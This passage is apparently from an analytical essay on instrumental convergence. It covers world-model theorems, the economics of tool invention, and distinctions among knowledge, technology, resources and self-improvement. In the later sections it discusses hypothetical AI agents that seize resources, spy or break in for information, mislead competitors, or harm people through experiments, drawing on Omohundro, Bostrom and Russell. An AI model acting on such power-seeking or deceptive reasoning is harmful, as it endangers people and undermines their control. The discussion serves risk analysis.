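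The observer can reconstruct the environment's true transition probabilities, to within the error bound, by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, instead fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that such methods may assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, which requires no knowledge of the environment.

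This result answers the defender of Brooks by showing that a set of habits that serves enough goals of enough depth contains the information in a predictive model, even if nobody designed it to. Richens and colleagues conclude that model-free training doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning a model. Brooks could still be right that an agent doesn't need an explicit model, stored separately from its habits and consulted before each action.

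### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At a depth of 1, the bound involves division by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for myopic agents, whose goals must all be met at the next step. It shows that even an optimal myopic agent's policy places no limit on any transition probability.

A myopic agent can act optimally if it knows which action is most likely to lead directly to the states it wants. Suppose a robot with two levers always pulls the left one when it wants a part immediately. An observer can infer that the left lever is at least as likely as the right to deliver the part, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. They could also be equal, at any value from 0 to 1, since either lever would then be optimal. The robot's choice therefore doesn't rule out any probability for the left lever.

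The robot knows how its levers rank, but it couldn't use that ranking to decide whether getting five parts in a row from the left lever is more likely than getting a delivery from a supplier. A decision like this depends on how probabilities combine over several steps, so the agent needs to know how large they are.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained each agent on a different record of random moves. They used ten agents for each of 11 record lengths, between 500 and 10,000 steps.

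They also used simpler bets than those in the proof, in which the agent chooses between a run of one outcome and a run of the opposite outcome. In the lever example, the best policy would bet on getting a part from a single pull (probability 0.3) over four failures in a row (0.24), but would bet on three failures in a row (0.34) over getting a part from a single pull. These two choices are enough to infer that the lever's probability of producing a part is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

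The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the training lengths and maximum goal depths.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The errors were smaller for agents with more experience, which could also handle deeper goals. Asking about goals deeper than 100 added little, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own estimates.

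Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth that the agents could handle, as it does in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work in practice, at least in small environments.

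But these agents were model-based, meaning that each had estimated the transition probabilities from its records and planned with them. The recovery procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its choices if the agent has one. The claim that a model-free agent would develop a model rests on the proof, not on this experiment.

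### Causal models and changed environments

An agent may also have to cope with changes to the environment itself. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier theorem about this case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model records which things cause which others, so it can predict what happens when someone changes one of them.

Suppose an inspector has to ship or scrap each part a machine makes, and a warning light is usually on when a part is defective. If someone tapes down the switch so that the light is always on, the inspector should ignore it. If someone damages the parts instead, the light is still a useful sign of a defect. An inspector who responds well in both cases must in effect know that defects turn on the light, not the reverse. Past records of the light and the defects may fit either direction of causation equally well.

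The proof uses the point at which an agent switches from one action to another. Suppose the light is covered and the inspector scores a point for each defective part scrapped and each good part shipped. An experimenter replaces a share q of the parts with defective ones and tells the inspector the value of q. If a share p of parts is naturally defective, the chance that the next part is defective is q + (1 − q)p, and the inspector should start scrapping when this passes one half. An inspector who switches at q = 0.375 is acting as if p = 0.2. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of interventions to recover the probabilities and the direction of each causal link.

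The recovered causal model is exact for an optimal agent in almost all environments. If an agent falls slightly short of the best expected utility, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit some weak causal links. A causal model is sufficient as well as necessary for this kind of adaptation, because an agent with a good one can work out good policies for the changed environments.

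The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as the inspector's verdict, which doesn't change the part. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) cites an extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

Richens and colleagues infer from the two results that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If the light and the defect always appear at the same moment, an agent can predict how often they occur together and plan for any goal in the unchanged factory without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this only if someone interfered with one of them.

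### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers only deterministic agents that see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At exactly one half, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a fair coin, whatever the odds, and we could learn nothing about the odds from its choices. Below one half, it has to favour the better button whenever the difference is large enough. The bound is looser than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and a depth of 51, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

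Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at goals with two alternatives, like the bets on unbroken runs. The original proof uses a larger set of goals, including "at most three parts from ten pulls", a single goal that covers 176 possible sequences of results. With the smaller set, the error falls faster as the depth increases.

The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. The theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to mean that a blindfolded robot must know its factory. This is possible because the goals set no deadline. A robot that moves at random will eventually pull the lever ten times, so it only needs knowledge to choose which button to press at the start. It may not be able to tell that it has achieved its goal.

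Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the robot could observe, and every state looked the same, the robot would not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. Real agents have deadlines and judge their progress by what they can observe, so this extension offers only limited support for the view that they need models of what they cannot see.

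The theorems of 2024 and 2025 assume that someone tells the agent which goal or environment it faces. Yamin and colleagues give the agent its goal but let it work out the environment from experience. Suppose two hotels have identical lobbies, with the fire exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. A guest who reliably gets out of both must reach the lobby remembering something that distinguishes the hotels. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's memory must differ between two environments whenever it comes close enough to the best result in both and the two require different actions in the same visible state.

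The guest does not need to remember differences that never affect what to do, such as the colour of the carpets upstairs. An observer can reconstruct how the environment responds to each action only if the guest's memory also supports good estimates of the value of many additional goals.

### Agents that are good at only some tasks

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that no realistic agent meets the 2025 theorem's standard of competence at every depth. It considers agents that choose their actions from the current state and goal alone. It proves that, for any failure rate below 1, every such agent that is not perfect does worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. Small errors accumulate in long sequences. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best policy to complete each step is less than half as likely to complete a sequence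 of 69 steps.

This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a depth and applies to any agent competent up to that depth. But Richens and colleagues also conclude that an observer can recover a model of any desired accuracy from an agent with a high failure rate by using deep enough goals. For the agents that Lu and colleagues describe, the failure rate rises as the goals get deeper, which limits the accuracy that deeper goals can guarantee.

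Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is δ, and δ is below one half, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, this comes to about 0.04. Most of that comes from the failure rate and would remain however large n became. Their main algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices fit it. A tester can therefore use it to test an agent in an environment the tester already understands, but not to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

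A model that is accurate only in parts is more realistic than one that is accurate everywhere. An agent that shops online has to predict what happens when it logs in or submits a payment form, because most of its tasks depend on those steps, but it can be wrong about pages it never needs.

### Having a model, using it and seeking to improve it

The theorems concern what information a competent agent's policy contains. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that an agent uses its model for anything, such as planning. If a book listed which road to take first between every pair of towns in a country, a patient reader could reconstruct much of the road network from it, but the book does not plan routes. An agent could likewise have a good response to every goal without working out the consequences of its actions. The word "contain" in the 2025 title therefore describes the proof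 better than "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

An agent can have a model of its environment without having sought one. The agents in the 2025 experiment learned from records of random moves, so they never chose an action in order to learn from it. The theorems would also apply to an agent whose developers had installed a finished model.

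A good model can reduce the reason to seek more information, because an agent that already knows fixed transition probabilities exactly has nothing more to learn about them. Similarly, a novice may press every button on a machine because they know less about it than an expert who presses only one.

The convergence thesis compares many possible agents, each with its own final goal, whereas the 2025 theorem concerns a single agent that can pursue many goals it is given. The theorem does not imply that an agent that only makes paperclips in one unchanging factory needs a model of its environment, unless that work requires competence at many different subgoals. Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" therefore does not meet the theorem's condition that a single agent can perform a wide range of tasks.

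Still, an agent sometimes has to seek out information to be competent. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts, at whatever speed its environment allows. In the hotel example, if every guest passes a sign with the hotel's name on the way to the lobby, a competent guest only has to remember it. But if the sign is down a side corridor and nothing else distinguishes the hotels, a guest who reliably finds the exit in both must first have gone to look at the sign. That guest will take a little longer than someone who already knew which hotel it was. If the detour took too long, a guest without that knowledge could not do nearly as well.

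## When making a tool beats working without one

A model of the environment helps an agent choose among the actions it can already take. A tool reduces the time or resources some of those actions require, or makes new actions possible, so even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can benefit from a tool such as a better drill. But making the drill takes time that the agent could have spent on its original task.

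### Using, choosing, adapting and inventing

An agent that "uses tools" may be using a tool someone gave it, choosing the right tool from several, adapting a tool it already has, or inventing one. Only adapting and inventing count as technology creation, because only they produce something new. An algorithm that an agent writes to speed up its own reasoning is a borderline case, since it also changes the agent.

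Psychologists have found that children can choose a suitable tool at a younger age than they can invent one. In one well-known task, a child tries to lift a small bucket out of a tall, narrow tube. Given a straight wire and a hooked one, most four-year-olds pick the hook. Given only a straight wire, about 5 per cent of children under five and about half of eight-year-olds solve the problem by bending it. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reviews these results and calls them unexpected, because the children had practised handling the wire and seemed to know everything they needed. Most four- and five-year-olds did solve the problem after they had used a ready-made hook.

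Choosing a tool and using it are also separate abilities. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds were better at selecting a working tool than at using it to get a toy out of a box. The same review points out that the hook task has only one accepted solution, which makes it a narrow test of invention. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer one ability from another. If an AI system picks the right program from a menu, that is little evidence that it could write such a program, or that it would do so unprompted.

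### Cheaper results and new results

Some tools reduce the time or effort an agent needs to get a result it could already get. A person can dig a trench with a spade, but an excavator does it faster. Other tools let an agent get results it could not get without them. For example, a microscope lets a biologist see bacteria that are too small to see with the naked eye.

Often a tool speeds up work that could be done without it. If a weather calculation takes three days by hand, a clerk can complete it but can't use it to forecast tomorrow's weather. A computer that does the same arithmetic in an hour makes that forecast possible.

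A tool that only saves effort usually has to be used many times before it saves more effort than it took to make, but a tool that makes a new result possible may be worth making for a single use if the result is valuable enough. An agent with one very ambitious task may therefore have as much reason to invent tools as an agent with a thousand routine tasks.

### Options that an agent can ignore

Finding a free tool can't make an agent worse off if the agent is an ideal reasoner and no other agents are around, because it can ignore the tool and carry on as before.

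A formal precursor of this argument, *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), studies people who choose a set of options now and will pick one item from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if she considers every set at least as good as any of its subsets. She may also strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. For example, a carpenter packing for a job that is equally likely to need holes or cuts would rather take both a drill and a saw than only one. If each tool is worth 10 on the right job and nothing on the wrong one, either tool alone has an expected value of 5, and the pair is worth 10.

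Kreps's theorem adds a consistency condition, that an item which adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one. Someone whose preferences satisfy both conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes and valued a set A at

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), over all x in A

Here s stands for a possible future taste and U(x, s) for the value of item x to someone with that taste. A new item can raise the maximum for some tastes but can't lower it for any, so it never lowers the total. Free information is harmless in Good's theorem for a similar reason. The formula also works if s stands for a future task, as in the carpenter's case. It then implies that an agent gains more from a varied toolbox when it doesn't know its future task than when it does.

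The argument works only if an agent can ignore a tool without any downside, and real agents can't always do that. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that giving AI web-browsing agents extra tools generally increased the amount of text they had to process, most of all in a system with a very large tool library. An agent that has to search through hundreds of tools must process the useless ones too. The argument also leaves out how other agents may react to what someone owns. A man carrying lock picks at night may attract the police even if he doesn't intend to use them.

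The argument's main limitation is that it applies only to tools the agent gets without effort. An agent that builds a tool can't recover the effort of building it by leaving it unused.

### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a job takes 10 steps by hand, where a step is a fixed amount of work, and an agent can spend 30 steps building a tool that cuts the job to 4 steps. Each use saves 6 steps, so after 5 uses the tool has saved as many steps as it took to build. The agent should build the tool if it has a hundred jobs to do, but not if it has only three.

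Inventions often fail. If the tool has an even chance of not working at all, the average saving per use falls to 3 steps and the agent needs 10 uses to break even. In general, if a tool costs C steps to build, works with probability p and will have n uses, and if the job takes h steps by hand and t steps with the tool, the expected gain from building it is

pn(h − t) − C

Suppose a tool takes 30 steps to build, saves 6 steps per use if it works, and has an even chance of failing. If the agent would use it 8 times, the expected gain from building it is 0.5 × 8 × 6 − 30 = −6 steps, so the agent should work by hand. If the agent knew that the design was sound, building the tool would save 18 steps.

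Now suppose a 5-step test would show beforehand whether the design works. Half the time it does, and the agent builds the tool and gains 18 steps. Otherwise the agent builds nothing. The expected gain is 0.5 × 18 − 5 = 4 steps, so the test makes the invention worth attempting, which it was not before. The table gives the expected gain in steps, compared with doing every job by hand.

| Uses ahead | Tool certain to work | Even chance, built blind | Even chance, tested first |
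|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | −12 | −2 |
| 8 | 18 | −6 | 4 |
| 12 | 42 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 | 90 | 30 | 40 |

The test has to be accurate as well as quick. If it were right only 80 per cent of the time, 8 future uses would make it worth 4.2 steps, less than the 5 it takes.

Understanding why things work helps inventors avoid designs that would fail. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued for a similar connection in whole societies. According to a Nobel Prize press release, he found that innovations follow one another in a self-sustaining process only if people know why things work as well as that they work. For most of history, people often lacked such explanations, and the growth that followed a discovery eventually levelled off.

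Invention also supports understanding, because some tools produce information. Suppose the agent could spend 12 steps making a gauge that cuts each test from 5 steps to 1. After three tests, the gauge would have saved as many steps as it took to make, and the agent could then check designs that had not been worth checking before. An agent with many designs to consider therefore has reason to build instruments before machines.

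The formula compares building a tool with working by hand, but an agent may have a better alternative. If it could adapt an old tool in 8 steps, and the adapted tool cut the job to 6 steps, building the new tool would be better only if the agent used it more than 11 times. To count as convergent in Arbital's sense, inventing therefore has to beat adapting, borrowing or buying a tool, as well as working by hand.

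Whether a tool is worth making also depends on how often the agent will actually use it. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), AI agents working on one set of office tasks made tools but used only about half of them in later tasks. An agent may also be able to do the arithmetic but not act on it. In *AllocBench* (2026), leading language models could allocate a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but not when deciding which tools to create.

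### Long horizons and early invention

The break-even calculation gives an agent more reason to make a tool when it has many similar jobs ahead and takes them into account. People show a similar pattern when they build. *Strategic housing decisions and the evolution of urban settlements* cites fieldwork among the Basarwa and Bakgalagadi of Botswana, which found that people put more into a dwelling the longer they expected to use the camp. A builder, like a toolmaker, has to do most of the work before getting any of the benefit.

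Nakawake and Kobayashi (2024), in *Exploring new technologies for the future generation*, model the case in which an agent can keep improving a tool for as long as it likes. The agent has a total time T. It spends a time t designing, which raises its output per hour to f(t), and uses the tool for the rest. Its total output is (T − t) × f(t), which is highest when

f′(t) / f(t) = 1 / (T − t)

The left side is the proportional improvement from a little more designing, and the right side is the share of the remaining time that this designing uses up. If f(t) = 1 + 2t and T = 1, the agent should design for a quarter of its time. If T = 2, it should design for 0.75, three times as long, although it has only twice as much time. If T is 0.5 or less, it should not design at all. A longer horizon never favours less designing, as long as the proportional improvement from extra designing does not grow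 as the tool gets better.

Nakawake and Kobayashi then tested people's behaviour with a computer game in which 100 students in Japan hunted with virtual arrowheads. On each of 50 days, a player could hunt or change the arrowhead's design. Some players worked alone, while others passed their final design to a second player. Some of those who passed it on received a bonus equal to the second player's earnings, which in the model has the same effect as doubling the time. In computer simulations, the best number of design days was 12 without the bonus and 22 with it.

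The lone players spent an average of 20.1 days on design. Players with the bonus spent 24.6, and those who passed on their design without a bonus spent 19.5, which was not significantly different from the lone players' average. A tool's future usefulness to somebody else therefore seems to have had little effect on design time unless the player shared in the benefit. The same should hold for an artificial agent. If neither its goal nor its training reward covers what happens after the current task, it has no reason to build a tool that will only be useful later, however many people would use it.

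All three groups designed more than the simulations recommended, and the extra designing by players with the bonus did not produce measurably better arrowheads. Nakawake and Kobayashi suggest that players could not tell when further improvement was no longer worthwhile, and that curiosity may have played a small part. With only 20 designers in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

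Arbital argues that an agent should invent early because the steps taken to build a tool are then spread over more uses. With 12 jobs ahead, the 30-step tool saves a net 42 steps if the agent builds it at once, 18 if it first does four jobs by hand, and none if it waits until five jobs are left. But waiting is sometimes better. For example, if doing two jobs by hand taught the agent enough to build the tool in 15 steps instead of 30, waiting would raise the net saving from 42 steps to 45.

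### Why an agent might leave a technology alone

According to Bostrom, the drawbacks of a new technology include the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it, and integrate it with the technology the agent already has. Suppose learning to use the 30-step tool takes another 12 steps, and connecting it to other equipment adds a step to every job. The agent then has to recover 42 steps at 5 per use, which takes nine uses instead of five. For the same reason, an office may be sensible to keep its old accounting software even if everyone agrees that the new program is better.

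An invention can harm people even if nobody forces them to use it. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom notes that handloom weavers who expected their skills to lose value may have had good reasons to oppose the looms. Competitors with power looms could undercut a weaver even if he refused to use one himself. Bostrom concludes that technological perfection is a convergent goal only if we judge a technology's costs and benefits in light of a particular agent's final goals and social setting. An agent can therefore have reason to develop a technology while trying to keep others from getting it.

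To set aside such rivalry, Bostrom considers a singleton, an agent so powerful that it faces no significant opposition. He expects it to develop many technologies, probably including self-replicating spacecraft and very precise manufacturing, because they would serve an extremely wide range of goals. But he gives five reasons why it might leave a particular technology undeveloped:

- It expects to have no use for the technology.
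- Development would cost too much for what the technology would achieve, or the agent cares too little about the future to invest.
- One of its final goals rules out that line of development.
- It is unsure of its own stability. For instance, a world government might avoid technology that would help rebels, or weapons that would make its collapse more destructive.
- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

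The second reason can apply to almost all invention if the agent is impatient enough. Suppose the agent in the break-even example has an endless series of jobs but values the steps saved on each job at a fixed fraction of those saved on the previous one. If that fraction is below 80 per cent, it will never build the tool. The other reasons mostly concern particular technologies, so an agent could accept all of them and still invent in other areas. A singleton would also have no arms race to win, which is a common motive for invention.

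### Do different goals lead to the same tools?

An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that makes diamonds may both invent tools, but not all the same ones. They could share a design for a power cable, but the paperclip maker also needs a die that bends wire into loops, which is useless for making diamonds. Goals differ most in their end results, so the tools for the last stages of production are likely to differ more than the tools for mining, transport or power. As with other strategies, toolmaking fits more goals when it is described broadly, since far more goals call for better tools than for a wire-bending die.

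Skill also affects whether agents converge on the same invention. Arbital observes that two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose solutions reflect their individual quirks. Likewise, highly capable engineers with different goals might design nearly the same cable, while less capable ones might each build a different mediocre one. The case that agents of limited ability will converge on inventing is therefore stronger than the case that they will converge on particular inventions.

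An article from the technology think tank IEET about Bostrom's thesis compares convergent subgoals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution, such as eyesight, which has evolved repeatedly because it is useful almost everywhere. Birds' beaks, by contrast, vary with what the birds eat. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection favours reproduction in every species, whereas the convergence thesis is about agents with different final goals.

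An agent also has to decide how general its tools should be. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* argues that agents will build general factories when different products share efficient manufacturing steps, or when equipment is so expensive that several products have to share it. In the second case, sharing may be worthwhile even if the factory makes each product less efficiently than a dedicated one would.

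Suppose an agent has two kinds of job, each taking 10 steps by hand. A specialized machine for either kind takes 30 steps to build and cuts each job of that kind to 4 steps. A general machine takes 40 steps to build and cuts jobs of both kinds to 5 steps each. The table gives the total steps for each approach, including building the machines.

| Jobs of each kind | By hand | General machine | Two special machines |
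|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 84 |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | 108 |
| 20 | 400 | 240 | 220 |

The general machine is best only for intermediate numbers of jobs, when neither kind is common enough to justify its own machine. With more than 10 jobs of each kind, the special machines take fewer resources overall. An agent with only one kind of job would never choose the general machine, since the special one takes fewer resources to build and use. A varied workload favours general tools up to a point, but a paperclip maker that runs for centuries would repeat jobs often enough to justify many highly specialized ones.

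The risk of failure can be another reason to make specialized tools. *Tool use as adaptation* describes research by Collard and colleagues, who found that among North American hunter-gatherers around the time of early contact with Europeans, groups in riskier environments tended to have richer toolkits. This fits the hypothesis that specialized, elaborate tools protect people against running out of food. A general-purpose spear may be good enough if missing an animal only delays a meal, but not if it leaves people hungry for the winter. The evidence is a correlation, and in the same researchers' study of societies that produced their own food, the diversity of tools depended more on population size.

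## How knowledge and technology differ from resources and self-improvement

A mining company that doubles its output may have found out where the ore is, built a better furnace, bought more fuel or stopped making planning mistakes. Each change affects a different part of the company's decision, though an outsider might describe them all as the company becoming more capable. The type of change affects how much the company gains and whether anyone else loses.

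### Four parts of a decision problem

Information determines what an agent's choices can depend on. For example, an agent that doesn't know where the ore is cannot follow the policy "dig where the ore is". Resources are the agent's inputs, and technology determines what it can do with them. In his 2007 speech, Omohundro names four basic resources that all computation and physical work require: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work).

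Let I stand for the agent's information, T for its technology and R for its resources. The expected utility of its best available policy is

V*(I, T, R) = max E[U | π, T], over all policies π that I and R allow

A real agent often falls short of V*, the highest expected utility it could achieve, because it reasons badly or lacks the time to think. If the shortfall is L, its expected utility is V* − L. Learning, invention and resource acquisition can all raise V*, while self-improvement reduces L.

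Suppose ore lies at one of two sites, with an equal chance of each, and a mining agent has 10 units of fuel. It has to commit all of them before it sees any results. Each unit yields 2 bars of metal at the right site and nothing at the wrong one, and poor planning wastes a fifth of the fuel. The agent's expected output is the amount of fuel, times the share it doesn't waste, times the bars per unit, times the chance of digging at the right site:

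10 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 8 bars

Without the waste, the output would be 10 bars, so V* is 10 and L is 2. Each of the four subgoals changes one number in the product.

| Change | Calculation | Expected bars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Learn which site has the ore | 10 × 0.8 × 2 × 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Build a furnace that yields 3 bars per unit | 10 × 0.8 × 3 × 0.5 | 12 | 4 |
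| Get 5 more units of fuel | 15 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 | 12 | 4 |
| Plan without waste | 10 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Learn the site and build the furnace | 10 × 0.8 × 3 × 1 | 24 | 16 |
| Make all four changes | 15 × 1 × 3 × 1 | 45 | 37 |

The furnace and the extra fuel both raise expected output to 12 bars, so an observer who sees only the output can't tell an agent that invents technology from one that accumulates resources. The observer could tell them apart by measuring output per unit of fuel, which the furnace raises from 0.8 bars to 1.2 and the extra fuel leaves unchanged. But learning about the site also raises output per unit of fuel, so to tell invention from learning, the observer would also have to check where the agent digs.

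The gains also reinforce one another. Separately, knowledge of the site is worth 8 bars and the furnace 4, but together they are worth 16, because the furnace gets more out of each unit of fuel and the knowledge lets the agent send every unit to the right place. Likewise, poor planning wastes 2 bars at the start but would waste 9 if the agent had made the other three changes. An agent that succeeds at one of these subgoals may therefore have more reason to pursue the others.

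Some changes make others less useful instead. If the agent invented a furnace that could get 2 bars per unit from ordinary rock at either site, the ore's location would no longer matter, so a survey would be worth nothing.

An agent that can't do everything at once has to decide what to do first. Omohundro proposes a "resource balance principle": an efficient system shifts resources among its parts until adding a little more to any of them would add the same expected utility. For example, if a body would gain more from a slightly larger heart than from slightly larger lungs, some of the lungs' space should go to the heart. Similar reasoning applies to the four subgoals. If each change in the table took a day, the mining agent should spend its first day learning the site. After that, the furnace and the extra fuel would each add 8 bars, and better planning would add 4.

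### Designs that many can use at once

Only one company can burn a given unit of fuel, but many can use copies of the same map at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, bases a theory of economic growth on this difference. He calls a good rival if one user's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it.

Fuel is rival and excludable, while the results of basic research are usually neither. Romer describes technology as nonrival but partly excludable. Any number of factories can use the same design, but the law or encryption may stop some of them from copying it. If inventors couldn't exclude anyone, firms would have little reason to pay for research.

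Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make twice as many, it needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need another design. If it had also spent twice as many hours on engineering and designed a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage. In general, if F is output, A stands for productive nonrival inputs such as designs, and X for rival inputs such as factories and workers, then

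F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

A second mining crew with its own fuel and furnace could use the first crew's map and furnace design. The furnace itself is rival, since it takes steel to build and only one crew can use it at a time. Invention therefore produces a nonrival design, but building anything from that design requires rival materials.

Romer treats the ability to add as rival, unlike a design. A person who can add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. This contrast is weaker for software. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might be able to swap memories and download skills. If one copy of an agent learned to plan without waste, the others could get that skill for little more than the cost of a file transfer. Each copy would still need computing hardware, which is rival.

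### Does learning or inventing bring an agent into conflict with people?

An agent can learn where the ore is without reducing what anyone else knows, but if it takes fuel, somebody else has less. The mining agent's need for any particular fact is also limited. A second copy of the map would be worth nothing to it, but another 10 units of fuel would be worth as much as the first 10. Omohundro traced "most of the scary scenarios" to resource acquisition and expected creativity to push AI systems in a more human direction. In his 2008 talk, he explained that almost every goal benefits from more resources, and that an agent doesn't automatically care whom it hurts in getting them.

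But learning can require a lot of resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a speculation by AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The machine's goal is only a proof, which is nonrival, but it needs matter and energy to find one.

A modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do. This depends on the agent caring about ever smaller chances of error and having no reason to leave resources unused.

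Some ways of learning do much more harm than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature, which takes nothing from anyone. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad doubts that such a system would need instructions so crude that they left out everything else people care about. The example still shows that an agent's experiments can be very dangerous to people even if its goal is good and the knowledge it seeks would benefit everyone.

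In the ore example, if the agent could try one unit of fuel at one site before committing the rest, and didn't waste that unit, it would expect 15.4 bars, only 0.6 fewer than the 16 it would expect if it had known the site from the start. Nobody else would lose anything unless they owned the land or wanted the fuel.

People may also restrict access to information an agent wants. If an intruder copies a hospital's private patient records, the hospital still has them, but the patients have lost their privacy. Omohundro expects agents to spy and break in to get information. Since information can be excludable without being rival, an agent may come into conflict with the information's owner even though both could use it.

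Knowledge can also help one party at another's expense. Suppose the right site has only enough ore for 16 bars. If the mining agent alone knows where it is, it can make all 16. If a competitor with the same equipment finds out and they share the ore equally, each can make 8. Although the map is nonrival, the ore is rival, so the agent has reason to hide the map or mislead the competitor.

An agent's knowledge and tools can also make it want more resources. Five extra units of fuel are worth 4 bars to the mining agent at the start, but 12 bars once it knows the site and has the better furnace. The better furnace would reduce its demand for fuel only if its goal were limited. If it needed an expected output of just 8 bars, for example, the furnace would cut the fuel required from 10 units to 6⅔.

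Bostrom makes a similar argument about space. The value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, and therefore on its technology. Technology can also make resources easier to acquire. An agent that can build a self-replicating probe could gradually colonize much of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, with a single successful launch. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the agent had little use for the extra resources.

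In other cases, knowledge may protect the weaker party by letting it keep others from using a resource it could not defend by force. Omohundro describes a hypothetical defence called "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its stored energy with a key that only it holds. If a stronger system attacks, the weak one destroys the key and the energy becomes useless to both. The stronger system then has a reason to trade instead of attacking.

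Learning and invention can be dangerous, as can resource acquisition and self-preservation. An agent can learn and invent without taking anything from people, but it can't acquire resources they already use without doing so. Whether its learning and invention take anything from people depends on how it learns, what materials its inventions require, and what it uses the results for.

### Cases that are hard to classify

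An agent's actions are often easier to classify than their results. Bostrom, for example, classes faster algorithms for an agent's own mind as technology. Omohundro treated them as a matter of efficiency in 2007, but in his 2008 talk he used them as an example of self-modification, because a system that learns or computes faster performs better from then on.

One of Omohundro's examples is a system that keeps compressed data in its main memory and expands the data in a small, fast memory called a cache. An agent that devises this technique has created technology. If it installs the technique in its own software and can then compare more plans before a deadline, it has also improved itself. It could do either without the other, by selling the technique without using it or by installing one that a human programmer wrote. Buying a faster processor might help it think just as much, but then it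 would have acquired a resource rather than created technology.

Mathematical knowledge is harder to classify. Suppose the mining agent has a complete survey of both sites but needs a long calculation to work out which has the ore. The survey already implies the answer, so an ideal reasoner with the same survey would know it at once. In the formula, the calculation leaves V* unchanged and reduces L, but in everyday speech the agent has learned where the ore is. A test of whether an agent will investigate its surroundings should therefore use a question that the agent can't answer by thinking longer about what it already knows.

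Knowledge about oneself is information, but not necessarily about the environment. If the mining agent discovers that its poor planning wastes a fifth of its fuel, its expected output stays at 8 bars until it fixes the problem. It could rewrite its planning software, which would be self-improvement, or let somebody else do the planning. Omohundro's argument that systems will study themselves before they change themselves gives them a reason to read their own code, but not to survey the mining sites. The boundary is less clear for a robot's body. The amount of fuel left in a robot's tank is a fact about both the robot and the physical world in which it has to act.

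A telescope involves several of these categories. Designing a new kind of telescope is technology creation, building one uses resources such as glass and metal, and looking through it provides information. Omohundro includes better sensors under resource acquisition, which makes it harder to distinguish an agent that wants information from one that wants more equipment. An agent could build a telescope and learn nothing because it never looked at the images, or it could get the information without building anything by asking an observatory for its photographs.

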